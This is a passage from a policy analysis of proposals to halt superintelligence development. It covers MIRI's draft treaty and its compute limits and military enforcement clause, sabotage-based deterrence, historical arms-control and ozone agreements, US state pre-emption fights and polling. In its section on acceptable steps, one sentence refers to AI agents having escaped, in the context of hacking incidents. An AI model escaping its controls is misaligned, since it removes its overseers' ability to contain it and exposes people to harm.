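The argument is weaker against an agreement that binds both countries, since neither could use the pause to overtake the other openly. Opponents would have to show that China could cheat on a large enough scale without anyone noticing. China might refuse to sign, but then the United States would not have to stop either.

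Trump says only China is happy about the opposition to AI and data centres, but Chinese commentators suspect American motives. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes a Global Times response that calls Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Who would gain from a slowdown depends on its terms, including whether the country that is behind is allowed to keep working until it catches up.

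### Chips and ideas accumulate

A limit on training would not by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from having ideas. When a pause ended, developers could use the accumulated chips and ideas, and AI might improve more in a few months than it otherwise would have in years. Researchers would then lose the chance to study intermediate models, whose smaller failures might have taught them how to handle later ones.

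Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If this continued through a five-year pause while the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, methods would become 243 times as efficient and the stock 32 times as large. Developers could then do the equivalent of nearly 8,000 times as much training as when the pause began. Methods would probably improve more slowly than this, because researchers could not test their ideas in large training runs.

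Article VIII of MIRI's draft would restrict research into more efficient training, better AI chips and new ways of making them. If everyone complied, only the factor of 32 from factories making existing designs would remain. The plan for inference-only chips would remove most of that too.

But a few people could still make an important discovery in secret. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of researchers could work on a different approach to AI with ordinary hardware, and that they would not be easy to detect.

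Governments could reduce the jump when a pause ends by lifting the limit in stages. If they raised it tenfold each year from 10²⁴ FLOP, it would take three years to reach 10²⁷, roughly the scale of today's largest runs, and evaluators could study each generation of models before the next. This works only if the pause ends by agreement, because a government that abandoned the treaty would have no reason to follow the schedule. The accumulation argument is therefore strongest against a long pause that is likely to collapse.

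### Governments control AI

A halt would let governments decide who may train advanced AI and what researchers may study. Critics already object to the surveillance involved in tracking chips, but Article VIII goes further by forbidding people to fund, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear law as a precedent. It makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Courts have not settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to publish details of the hydrogen bomb.

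Penalties might be severe. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 research staff but that 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many of the attendees might not know whether their work was legal.

One reply to the objection that a pause would concentrate power is that private control of superintelligence would concentrate it even more. This is a good reply for readers who expect someone to build superintelligence soon. Readers who don't would be accepting a definite loss of freedom to prevent one they consider unlikely. Governments could limit training without restricting research, but the limit would become less effective each year as methods improved. A short pause could therefore avoid most of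 the objection by limiting only training, but a halt lasting decades probably could not.

### Article XII and the risk of war

Article XII of MIRI's draft lets a state act alone to stop someone from building superintelligence, by seizing chips, by sabotage or, as a last resort, by military force. It also covers imminent violations and countries that never signed. Except in an emergency, the state should first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

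The action must be necessary and proportionate and minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical". A state may not use it as a pretext to seize territory or resources or to overthrow a government. It must publicly name its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The attack must end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, the other side verifiably gives up the hardware, or the attacking state decides the threat is over. If the governing council later finds the action was unjustified, it can call for sanctions or impose extra monitoring.

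Most of these limits on attacks rely on the attacker's judgment. The attacker decides whether its evidence is credible and whether there is time to try sanctions, and the council reviews the decision only afterwards. Because the draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, repeating the training run behind DeepSeek-R1 could be grounds for an attack. Countries outside the agreement would also not have promised to refrain from retaliating.

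The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft relies on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers would not extend it to a danger that is still developing.

Scher and colleagues cite several past attacks as precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but China does, so these cases are poor evidence that a country could attack a Chinese data centre without starting a much larger war.

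Scher and colleagues argue that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty allows, and that written rules make the threat clearer and misuse less likely. This argument is reasonable if all the major powers come to fear superintelligence. If only one does, it may believe the treaty justifies an attack that the target would treat as an act of war.

### Deterrence without an agreement

Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate the others, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have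 good reason to sabotage any project that came close to building it, first by secretly corrupting its training and, if that failed, by damaging its data centres.

If every government expects sabotage, none is likely to try to build superintelligence alone. The theory is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack because they expect a devastating response. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that this kind of deterrence will become the norm as governments recognise the possibility.

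Deterrence does not require a signed agreement, and countries could keep developing AI that did not alarm their rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as an alternative to racing because it would slow both sides. If deterrence worked, it would do much of what a halt agreement is meant to do.

The threat depends on each country knowing what the other is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a country could miss a decisive advance, or mistake normal work for a threat and sabotage it. If a country watched 20 foreign projects and had a 1 percent chance of misreading each one in a given year, it would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm within five years.

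Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, where he and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* responds that the most plausible route to dominance is fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to today's AI-assisted research. A lead of a few months might then grow very quickly. But such rapid growth would also leave a rival less time to notice the danger and decide whether to attack.

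Better computer security could make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became hard to sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be very unstable. Yet companies need better security to prevent the theft of their models.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Assurance would probably require sharing some of the same information as a halt agreement. Deterrence on its own carries at least as much risk of war as Article XII, because it relies on the same kinds of attack but has no inspectors who could show that a suspicion was mistaken.

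### Steps that opponents could still accept

The Trump administration already accepts government testing if it is voluntary and serves national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the June order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. If companies cooperate, testing under the order could give officials experience with unreleased models, but only with their cyber capabilities. The administration could support chip-location checks because they help keep American chips out of China, and it has already agreed to an incident channel with Beijing.

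Amodei supports embedded evaluators and limits on AI research done by AI because he thinks they would make continued development safer. He also welcomes the incident channel, as long as the United States keeps its export controls.

Sacks might be open to clearer liability for cyberattacks by AI models, since he thinks the risk of lawsuits already gives companies a reason to be careful. He has not proposed such a law, but it would suit people who distrust licensing, because courts would act after harm occurred and no official would have to approve each model.

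People who favour deterrence have their own reasons to want hotlines and information about foreign data centres, which would reduce the risk of sabotage by mistake. Those who favour adaptation could support incident reports and better cyber defences. The June order also sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse would do little to bring about a halt, but it could limit the damage if AI agents escaped again.

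Some of this support would disappear if the measures began to limit American companies, for instance if location checks covered chips that never left the United States.

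## Whether small steps lead to larger ones in time

Some people who support hotlines, incident reports and chip-location checks would never vote for a halt. For advocates of a halt, much of the value of these measures depends on whether they lead to something larger in time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One of its notes discusses governments that would rather start with smaller steps and keep open the option of shutting down AI research later. MIRI does not recommend this, because it thinks the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and may not become much clearer before it is too late. According to the note, MIRI's Technical Governance Team is still working on proposals for those governments.

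The two answers are compatible. Asking for a hotline would waste time if a government were ready to sign a halt today, but if it were not, advocates who refused to work on anything smaller than a halt would have nothing ready when it changed its mind. No government has offered to sign, which favours the governance team's work for now.

ControlAI took a similar position in *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023). It called for a worldwide cap on training at 10²⁴ FLOP. If governments could not impose the cap immediately, it wanted them to at least build the institutions to impose it later. Three years later, there is no cap and no international body that could enforce one.

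### How a step can help or get in the way

An early step can create an institution that a later agreement needs. Governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, more than a decade before the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, so the treaty could assign inspections to it. No such agency exists for AI, so the If Anyone Builds It draft has to create one. The draft also gives each country 120 days to find its large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. A country that already had a chip register might meet that deadline, but Green-Lowe estimates that the United States would need several months just to list its data centres, which suggests that a country without a register would miss it.

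A step can also create new supporters. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) describes the "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey. Early climate policy helps a clean-energy industry grow, the industry lobbies for more ambitious policy, and that policy helps the industry grow further. AI rules could do something similar for auditors and for companies that make verification equipment. These firms would have good reason to support stricter regulation but much less reason to support a halt, since auditors, for example, need models to audit. The spiral might therefore stop well short of a halt. Makers of inference-only chips are an exception, because a pause would increase demand for their product.

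The main danger is that a small step replaces a larger one. Politicians who have passed a law on AI can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem, and the alarm that made the law possible may fade. Companies that have adjusted to a mild rule may defend it against a stricter one, and the mild rule may even make the stricter one illegal.

### The ozone agreements

The ozone treaties are the best example of a small agreement leading quickly to a large one. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were chiefly responsible, and the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ones by the end of the century. In London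 in June 1990, the protocol's members agreed to stop using them altogether by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. World production of CFCs has since fallen by about 99 percent, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

The ozone hole probably did more than the convention to speed up action, but the design of the agreements also helped. Governments at the Vienna meeting had asked for talks on a protocol, so a process was already under way when news of the hole came. The protocol required regular scientific reviews and let its members tighten existing limits by a vote, without every parliament having to ratify the change. MIRI's annotated treaty would allow faster changes. The head of its agency could change a training limit immediately if delay posed a security risk, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it.

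The comparison with AI fails in several ways. CFCs were a small part of the chemical industry, and the largest producer, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Nobody thought CFCs would decide the balance of power. A tonne of CFCs also did as much damage in 1990 as in 1985, so a limit in tonnes stayed equally strict, whereas a fixed limit in FLOP allows more capable AI every year because better methods get more out of each operation.

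### Nuclear tests and nuclear weapons

The test ban of August 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The parties promised in its preamble to seek an end to all tests, but the treaty allowed underground tests, and both the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after signing it than before. Radioactive fallout had been the main reason for public anger about testing. Once the tests moved underground, the anger subsided, and governments had less reason to ban the remaining tests.

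A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in September 1996, 33 years after the partial ban of 1963. It has never entered into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The 1963 ban is the clearest case of a partial measure relieving the pressure for a complete one, although the Cold War would have made a complete ban difficult anyway.

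The 1996 treaty was still useful. From 1999 to 2025, only North Korea announced nuclear tests. States also built most of the treaty's monitoring network, about 300 stations that detect nuclear explosions, without waiting for the treaty to take effect. An AI agreement that stalled in the same way might also leave working verification equipment behind. But seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, whereas AI inspectors would need permission to enter data centres.

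The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The first promise has mostly held, but the second led to little for a long time. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, and START, which limited the United States and Russia to 6,000 deployed strategic warheads each, came only in 1991, after nine years of intermittent talks. In 1995, the countries without nuclear weapons agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, partly in exchange for a commitment to complete a full nuclear test ban by 1996. They lost their leverage by agreeing, and the test ban has never taken effect. Chinese negotiators could take this as a warning against accepting a permanent limit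 in return for a later American concession.

India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The treaty survived these failures. MIRI thinks an agreement on superintelligence could not survive even one, because it regards a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, a step that gradually brings in most countries is not enough, even if such steps have worked well in other fields.

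### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came from a deliberate decision to take the easier step. In 1968, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, with no system for verifying compliance. One of its articles committed members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. A convention against those, with inspections, opened for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years after the first.

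The Biological Weapons Convention is a much less encouraging case. In 1986, its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations about certain laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added vaccine plants. For decades, fewer than half of the members made the declarations. Talks on an inspection system began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose its drug companies' secrets. The convention still had no inspectors half a century after it took effect.

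The same thing could happen if superintelligence were banned first and verification left for later. American AI companies already have trade secrets to protect, and a president who disliked inspections could use almost the same arguments as in 2001. Verification should be easier for AI than for biological weapons, which can be made in a small laboratory that looks like a vaccine plant, at least while training a frontier model still takes a huge number of specialised chips.

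### Experiments on substitution

Three researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities tested whether a minor measure reduces support for a major one, in six experiments published in 2019. The minor measure was a nudge that put electricity customers on a renewable-energy plan unless they opted out. The major measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. In one experiment, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. Seventy percent of those who could only accept or reject the tax accepted it, compared with 55 percent of those who could also choose the nudge, alone or together with the tax.

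When the researchers repeated the experiment with 800 people, support for the tax fell by only about 8 points, which could have been due to chance. In another experiment, which stressed how much the tax would cost, support fell from 45 to 26 percent when an energy nudge was available but did not fall when the nudge concerned retirement savings. This suggests that people saw the energy nudge as a substitute for the tax and were not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

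Policy experience did not prevent the effect. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had held policy-related jobs, 76 percent supported the tax when they considered it first, compared with 59 percent when they had already decided on the nudge.

The order in which people considered the two measures affected support for the tax but not for the energy nudge. In an experiment with 1,208 people, about 86 percent supported the nudge whether they considered it before or after the tax. Asking for the larger measure first therefore did not reduce support for the smaller one, which gives some support to the PauseAI US practice of asking for a pause first. But the experiment did not test the risk that listeners end the meeting, as congressional staff did when they heard the word "ban".

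Telling people beforehand how little the nudge would achieve reduced the problem. In the last experiment, 60 percent supported the tax after considering the nudge, compared with 72 percent of those who had first been told this. Support for the nudge hardly changed. An advocate of a US–China hotline could likewise say openly that a hotline will not slow AI development. But all these decisions were hypothetical, and a halt would not raise people's heating bills as a carbon tax does, so the size of the effect may be quite different for AI.

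Voluntary programmes by companies can have the same effect. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, environmental activists and government officials from seeking stricter laws. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The White House accord of September 2026 comes close to full participation, since its signatories include nearly all the leading American AI developers.

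There is also evidence on the other side. Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, surveyed Swiss voters just before a June 2021 referendum on a climate law. People who thought earlier policies had helped citizens cut their emissions were more willing to accept higher carbon prices. This link was especially clear among conservatives and people who did not consider climate change an important issue.

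The survey randomly assigned carbon-price proposals but not people's opinions of earlier policies, so people who already favoured climate action may simply have judged those policies more kindly. Voters then narrowly rejected the law. The earlier policies included subsidies and electric-car programmes, which give people something they can see. An incident report to the Commerce Department gives the public nothing comparable, so the Swiss result may apply better to steps such as free protection against AI-enabled hacking.

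### Whether a radical demand helps a moderate one

PauseAI US expects its demand for a pause to make moderate measures easier to pass. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested a similar idea in two experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers separately varied whether the first group's agenda and its tactics were moderate or radical. They described the second group, which was moderate, in the same words to everyone.

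In the climate experiment, the radical agenda was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The radical tactics were damaging companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group was 73.2 points when the first group used these tactics and 69.3 when the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. The radical agenda made a difference of only about half a point, which could easily have been chance. In the animal rights experiment, tactics also affected support for the moderates and agendas did not, although a radical agenda made people identify slightly more with the moderates. In both experiments, radical groups themselves lost support.

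A ban on superintelligence is a radical agenda, but ControlAI pursues it with briefings and letters, which are moderate tactics. The experiments give little reason to think that this combination helps or harms moderate measures. In the earlier comparison of three steps, the ban's ranking depended on how much campaigning for it changed the chance of chip-location reporting. If that change were half a percentage point, campaigning for the ban would gain about 0.22 in total, well below the 0.7 from campaigning for chip-location reporting directly. This estimate makes the large assumption that public support for a group can stand in for the chance of passing a law.

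Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably made the second seem more reasonable by contrast. In real politics, opponents also try to tie moderates to radicals. Other results are mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, describes two experiments that used invented newspaper articles about protest movements. In the British experiment, with 485 participants, a radical wing increased support for the moderates in a movement against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. In the American one, with 455 participants, the movement opposed fracking, and a radical wing reduced support for the radicals instead.

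### When a weak law blocks a stronger one

A small step can legally block larger ones if it pre-empts them. The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that weak federal standards can "effectively function as a moratorium" by stopping states from passing strict ones.

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several ways to block state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Executive Order 14365 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting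 state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to do this.

Pressure on states to weaken or drop AI laws has worked even without a federal statute. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a version that EPIC says lacks many of the original safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee with no votes against it. The White House then called it "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate. A small step can therefore be reversed or blocked before it leads to a larger one.

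Congress could block the states more securely. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast. One signer, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, who wrote his state's failed bill, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

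The original FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause would probably have blocked the licensed evaluators and the accounts of computing power in California's plan, though perhaps not the shutdown orders. If those orders had survived, California could still have stopped a dangerous model, but it would have had much less information for deciding when to do so.

Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in force, but courts would still have to decide which laws are stronger. A state law might require reports within 48 hours instead of the federal 72 but cover fewer kinds of incident. A company could then argue that the law was weaker overall.

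Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, wants a single national standard because differing state rules are expensive for smaller companies and may drive some services out of a state. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a projection based on the group's own assumptions.

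A better argument for pre-emption is that states are poorly placed to deal with superintelligence, because they cannot negotiate with China and a company can move its work to a state with weaker rules. Even Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. An advocate of a halt might sensibly accept pre-emption in exchange for a strong federal regulator that can stop training, but not for a law that only requires disclosure. Refusing any compromise is also risky. Knapp fears that the dispute could keep any federal law from passing.

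State laws also provide the best evidence from AI policy that small steps lead to larger ones. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. New York passed a similar law, and Illinois built on both states' work. By the end of 2026, a California state agency was recommending shutdown powers that went further than SB 1047. The hacking incidents of that summer may explain much of the change, and the recommendations are not yet law. But SB 53 had given California definitions and a reporting system to extend, and a freeze on state AI laws in 2025 would have prevented that.

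### How quickly a compute threshold wears out

Even if small steps lead to a halt, it may come too late. One way to measure the time available is by how long a compute threshold remains useful as training methods improve.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP already allows more capable models than it did when it was first proposed. Miotti and Wasil proposed it in 2023, putting it at around the size of ChatGPT, and MIRI proposed the same limit two years later. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 27 times as much at the end of 2023. Scher and colleagues say that models at their limit will be more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

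If the compute needed for a capability falls by a constant factor each year, the number of years it takes to fall from one threshold to another is the logarithm of the ratio between the thresholds divided by the logarithm of that factor. The ratio between 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP is 100, so at a threefold improvement each year the fall takes log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. Scher and colleagues cite the threefold estimate. The faster rates in the table are assumptions, included because the result depends heavily on the rate.

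| Yearly improvement | From 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | From 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP | From 10²⁹ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

The first column of times matters because MIRI's draft would leave training below 10²² FLOP unmonitored. At full speed, 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside a declared facility, perform that many operations in about a week. The next column gives the time until someone could repeat a training run of roughly today's largest scale within MIRI's limit. Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take, so the last column uses an assumed figure of 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods, a hundred times more than those runs.

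Training methods probably could not keep improving at the highest rates. If they became 60 times more efficient each year for five years, 16 H100s could repeat today's largest training runs in less than two minutes, which is hard to believe. A high rate could still hold for a year or two, particularly for developers who are catching up and can train on the outputs of better models.

The same arithmetic applies to a three-year freeze on state laws. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. A model that needs that much compute to train today would need about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or about 5 × 10²³ if it improved sixfold a year. Developers could then build models as capable as today's frontier models without coming under the law, and the freeze would prevent states from regulating them. The leading companies would presumably still exceed the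 threshold because they keep training larger models, so the gap would mainly apply to developers behind them.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold, as the annotated treaty allows, but they would soon have to monitor much smaller owners. To offset a hundredfold improvement, they would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about a sixth of one H100, roughly the power of a single high-end gaming card. AI would then lose much of what makes it easier to monitor than biology, where dangerous work can happen in an ordinary building. MIRI's restrictions on research aim to prevent this by slowing the improvement. Hotlines, audits and incident reports do not slow it, so the thresholds become less effective while governments work through the early stages.

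### The time that treaties take

The ozone agreements, the fastest of the sequences above, took just over five years to get from the Vienna Convention to a complete phase-out. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² after five years. If it fell sixfold a year, the capabilities of today's largest training runs would fit under MIRI's limit with more than a year to spare. The IAEA preceded the Non-Proliferation Treaty by almost 13 years, and the two test bans were 33 years apart. A route to a halt that took as long as either would almost certainly be too slow.

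Automating AI research could shorten the time further. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for this range from 2028 to 2033. A five-year sequence that began now would end around the start of 2032, after the earliest of those dates. This supports MIRI's advice against starting small, but only if a faster route exists. A president who opposes a halt will probably be in office until January 2029, and asking for a treaty instead of a chip register would not change that.

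Treaty negotiations can also move quickly at the end. Talks on a nuclear test ban began in Geneva in October 1958 and continued for almost five years, but the final round, in Moscow in July 1963, took less than two weeks. By then, scientists had argued at length about which explosions each side could detect, and leaders could settle for banning only the tests that were easiest to monitor. An AI agreement might come just as quickly after a serious accident, but only if the technical work had already been done.

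The steps most worth taking are therefore those that shorten the time between a decision to halt and a working halt, and they can be worth taking even if they cause some substitution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt agreement has a 5 percent chance of being reached and, if reached, a 40 percent chance of working. A chip register raises the second figure to 70 percent but lowers the first by letting politicians claim that they have already acted. The register still helps unless the chance of an agreement falls by more than 43 percent, to below about 2.9 percent. The largest drop in the carbon-tax experiments, from 45 to 26 percent, was a reduction of 42 percent. If a voluntary accord did nothing to make a halt work, any substitution at all would make a successful halt less likely.

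## How much political support the different steps have

A chip register can bring a halt closer only if a legislature passes a law to create it, and a halt agreement would have to outlast the government that signed it. Both depend on how many voters and legislators support them, and how strongly. Most of the evidence on this support comes from the United States, where pollsters now ask about AI almost every month.

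### What the polls asked

The best-known poll on a pause is Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults by the group that published the 2023 open letter. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels, compares more of the alternatives. In September, the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

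Two surveys cover international measures. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports interviews with 1,002 registered voters in May. *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, covers 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. The table paraphrases the choices offered to respondents, except where it quotes them.

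| Step | Source | Choice offered | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and pause | Common Dreams | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose | 72% support | 63% support |
| Pause | Future of Life Institute | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% support | – | – |
| Pause | AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | – | – |
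| Pause | AI Policy Institute | The same temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards | – | – |
| Testing | AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% support, 13% oppose | 72% support | 72% support |
| International | AI Policy Institute | Coordinate with allies on standards | 55% support, 26% oppose | 55% support | 49% support |
| International | Fox News | Coordinate with other countries, or act independently | 51% coordinate, 49% act independently | About 60% coordinate | About 60% act independently |
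| International | Program for Public Consultation | Treaties to regulate large-scale AI | Large majorities in favour | At least two-thirds in nearly every area | At least two-thirds in nearly every area |

Testing has the most secure majority, because few people oppose it and the parties agree on it. Support for a pause ranges from 21 to 64 percent, and most of that range comes from a single survey.

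### How wording and sponsors change the answer

The AI Policy Institute asked voters two questions about the same temporary ban, which would have barred systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters strongly preferred the ban to no regulation, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by three to one. A campaigner could honestly quote either result, and a legislator who saw only one would be badly misinformed.

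In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. At least 48 percent must therefore have both agreed with that statement and preferred standards to the temporary ban. These answers can be consistent, because the ban covered every more powerful system and the statement covered only AI smarter than humans. This is some evidence that the narrow prohibition Miotti wants would be more popular than a pause on all advanced models. But the statement mentioned no downsides or objections, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys.

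The Future of Life Institute's other figure of 64 percent, for superhuman AI, combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never allow it. Majorities supported both "slow, heavily regulated" development and an immediate pause, which suggests that many respondents wanted more caution but had no firm view on the method. Only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in its press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the 95 percent must include people who want slow development and probably some with no opinion.

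Pollsters with no stake in a pause find the same worry about AI but less support for stopping its development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most of the 2,051 adults surveyed in mid-September 2026 wanted to slow AI development, but few wanted to stop it completely. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 2,140 adults in an AP-NORC survey later that month thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Sponsors seem to influence the results mainly by choosing which questions to ask.

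Support for a treaty is the hardest to judge. Fox News asked people to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, and many Republicans may have heard that as a question about national sovereignty. The Maryland researchers asked whether people favoured particular treaties, and they usually brief respondents on the arguments for and against first. The same voter could easily favour a treaty in the Maryland survey and independence in the Fox News one. None of these questions mentioned stopping development or letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres, so the support they measured may not extend to an agreement to halt development.

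Even the age pattern changes between surveys. The AI Policy Institute found that 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and older. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that younger people were more worried in the AP-NORC survey, where 70 percent of those under 30 wanted slower development, compared with 60 percent of those 60 and older. The questions differed, and so did the sampling, since AP-NORC selects its panel at random. Campaigners should probably not choose a target audience from either result alone.

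### Whether the issue changes votes

A voter can support a ban and still choose a candidate for other reasons. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), a July survey of 1,100 likely voters, 28 percent named threats to democracy as their top issue, 27 percent the economy, 16 percent immigration and 13 percent healthcare. AI and all other issues together made up the remaining 16 percent.

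AI looks far more important in responses to other questions. In the Fox News survey, 77 percent called AI regulation extremely or very urgent for the federal government. In exit polling cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were crucial or a major factor in their decision. People can call any number of issues urgent or major but can name only one as the most important. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as someone afraid of superintelligence.

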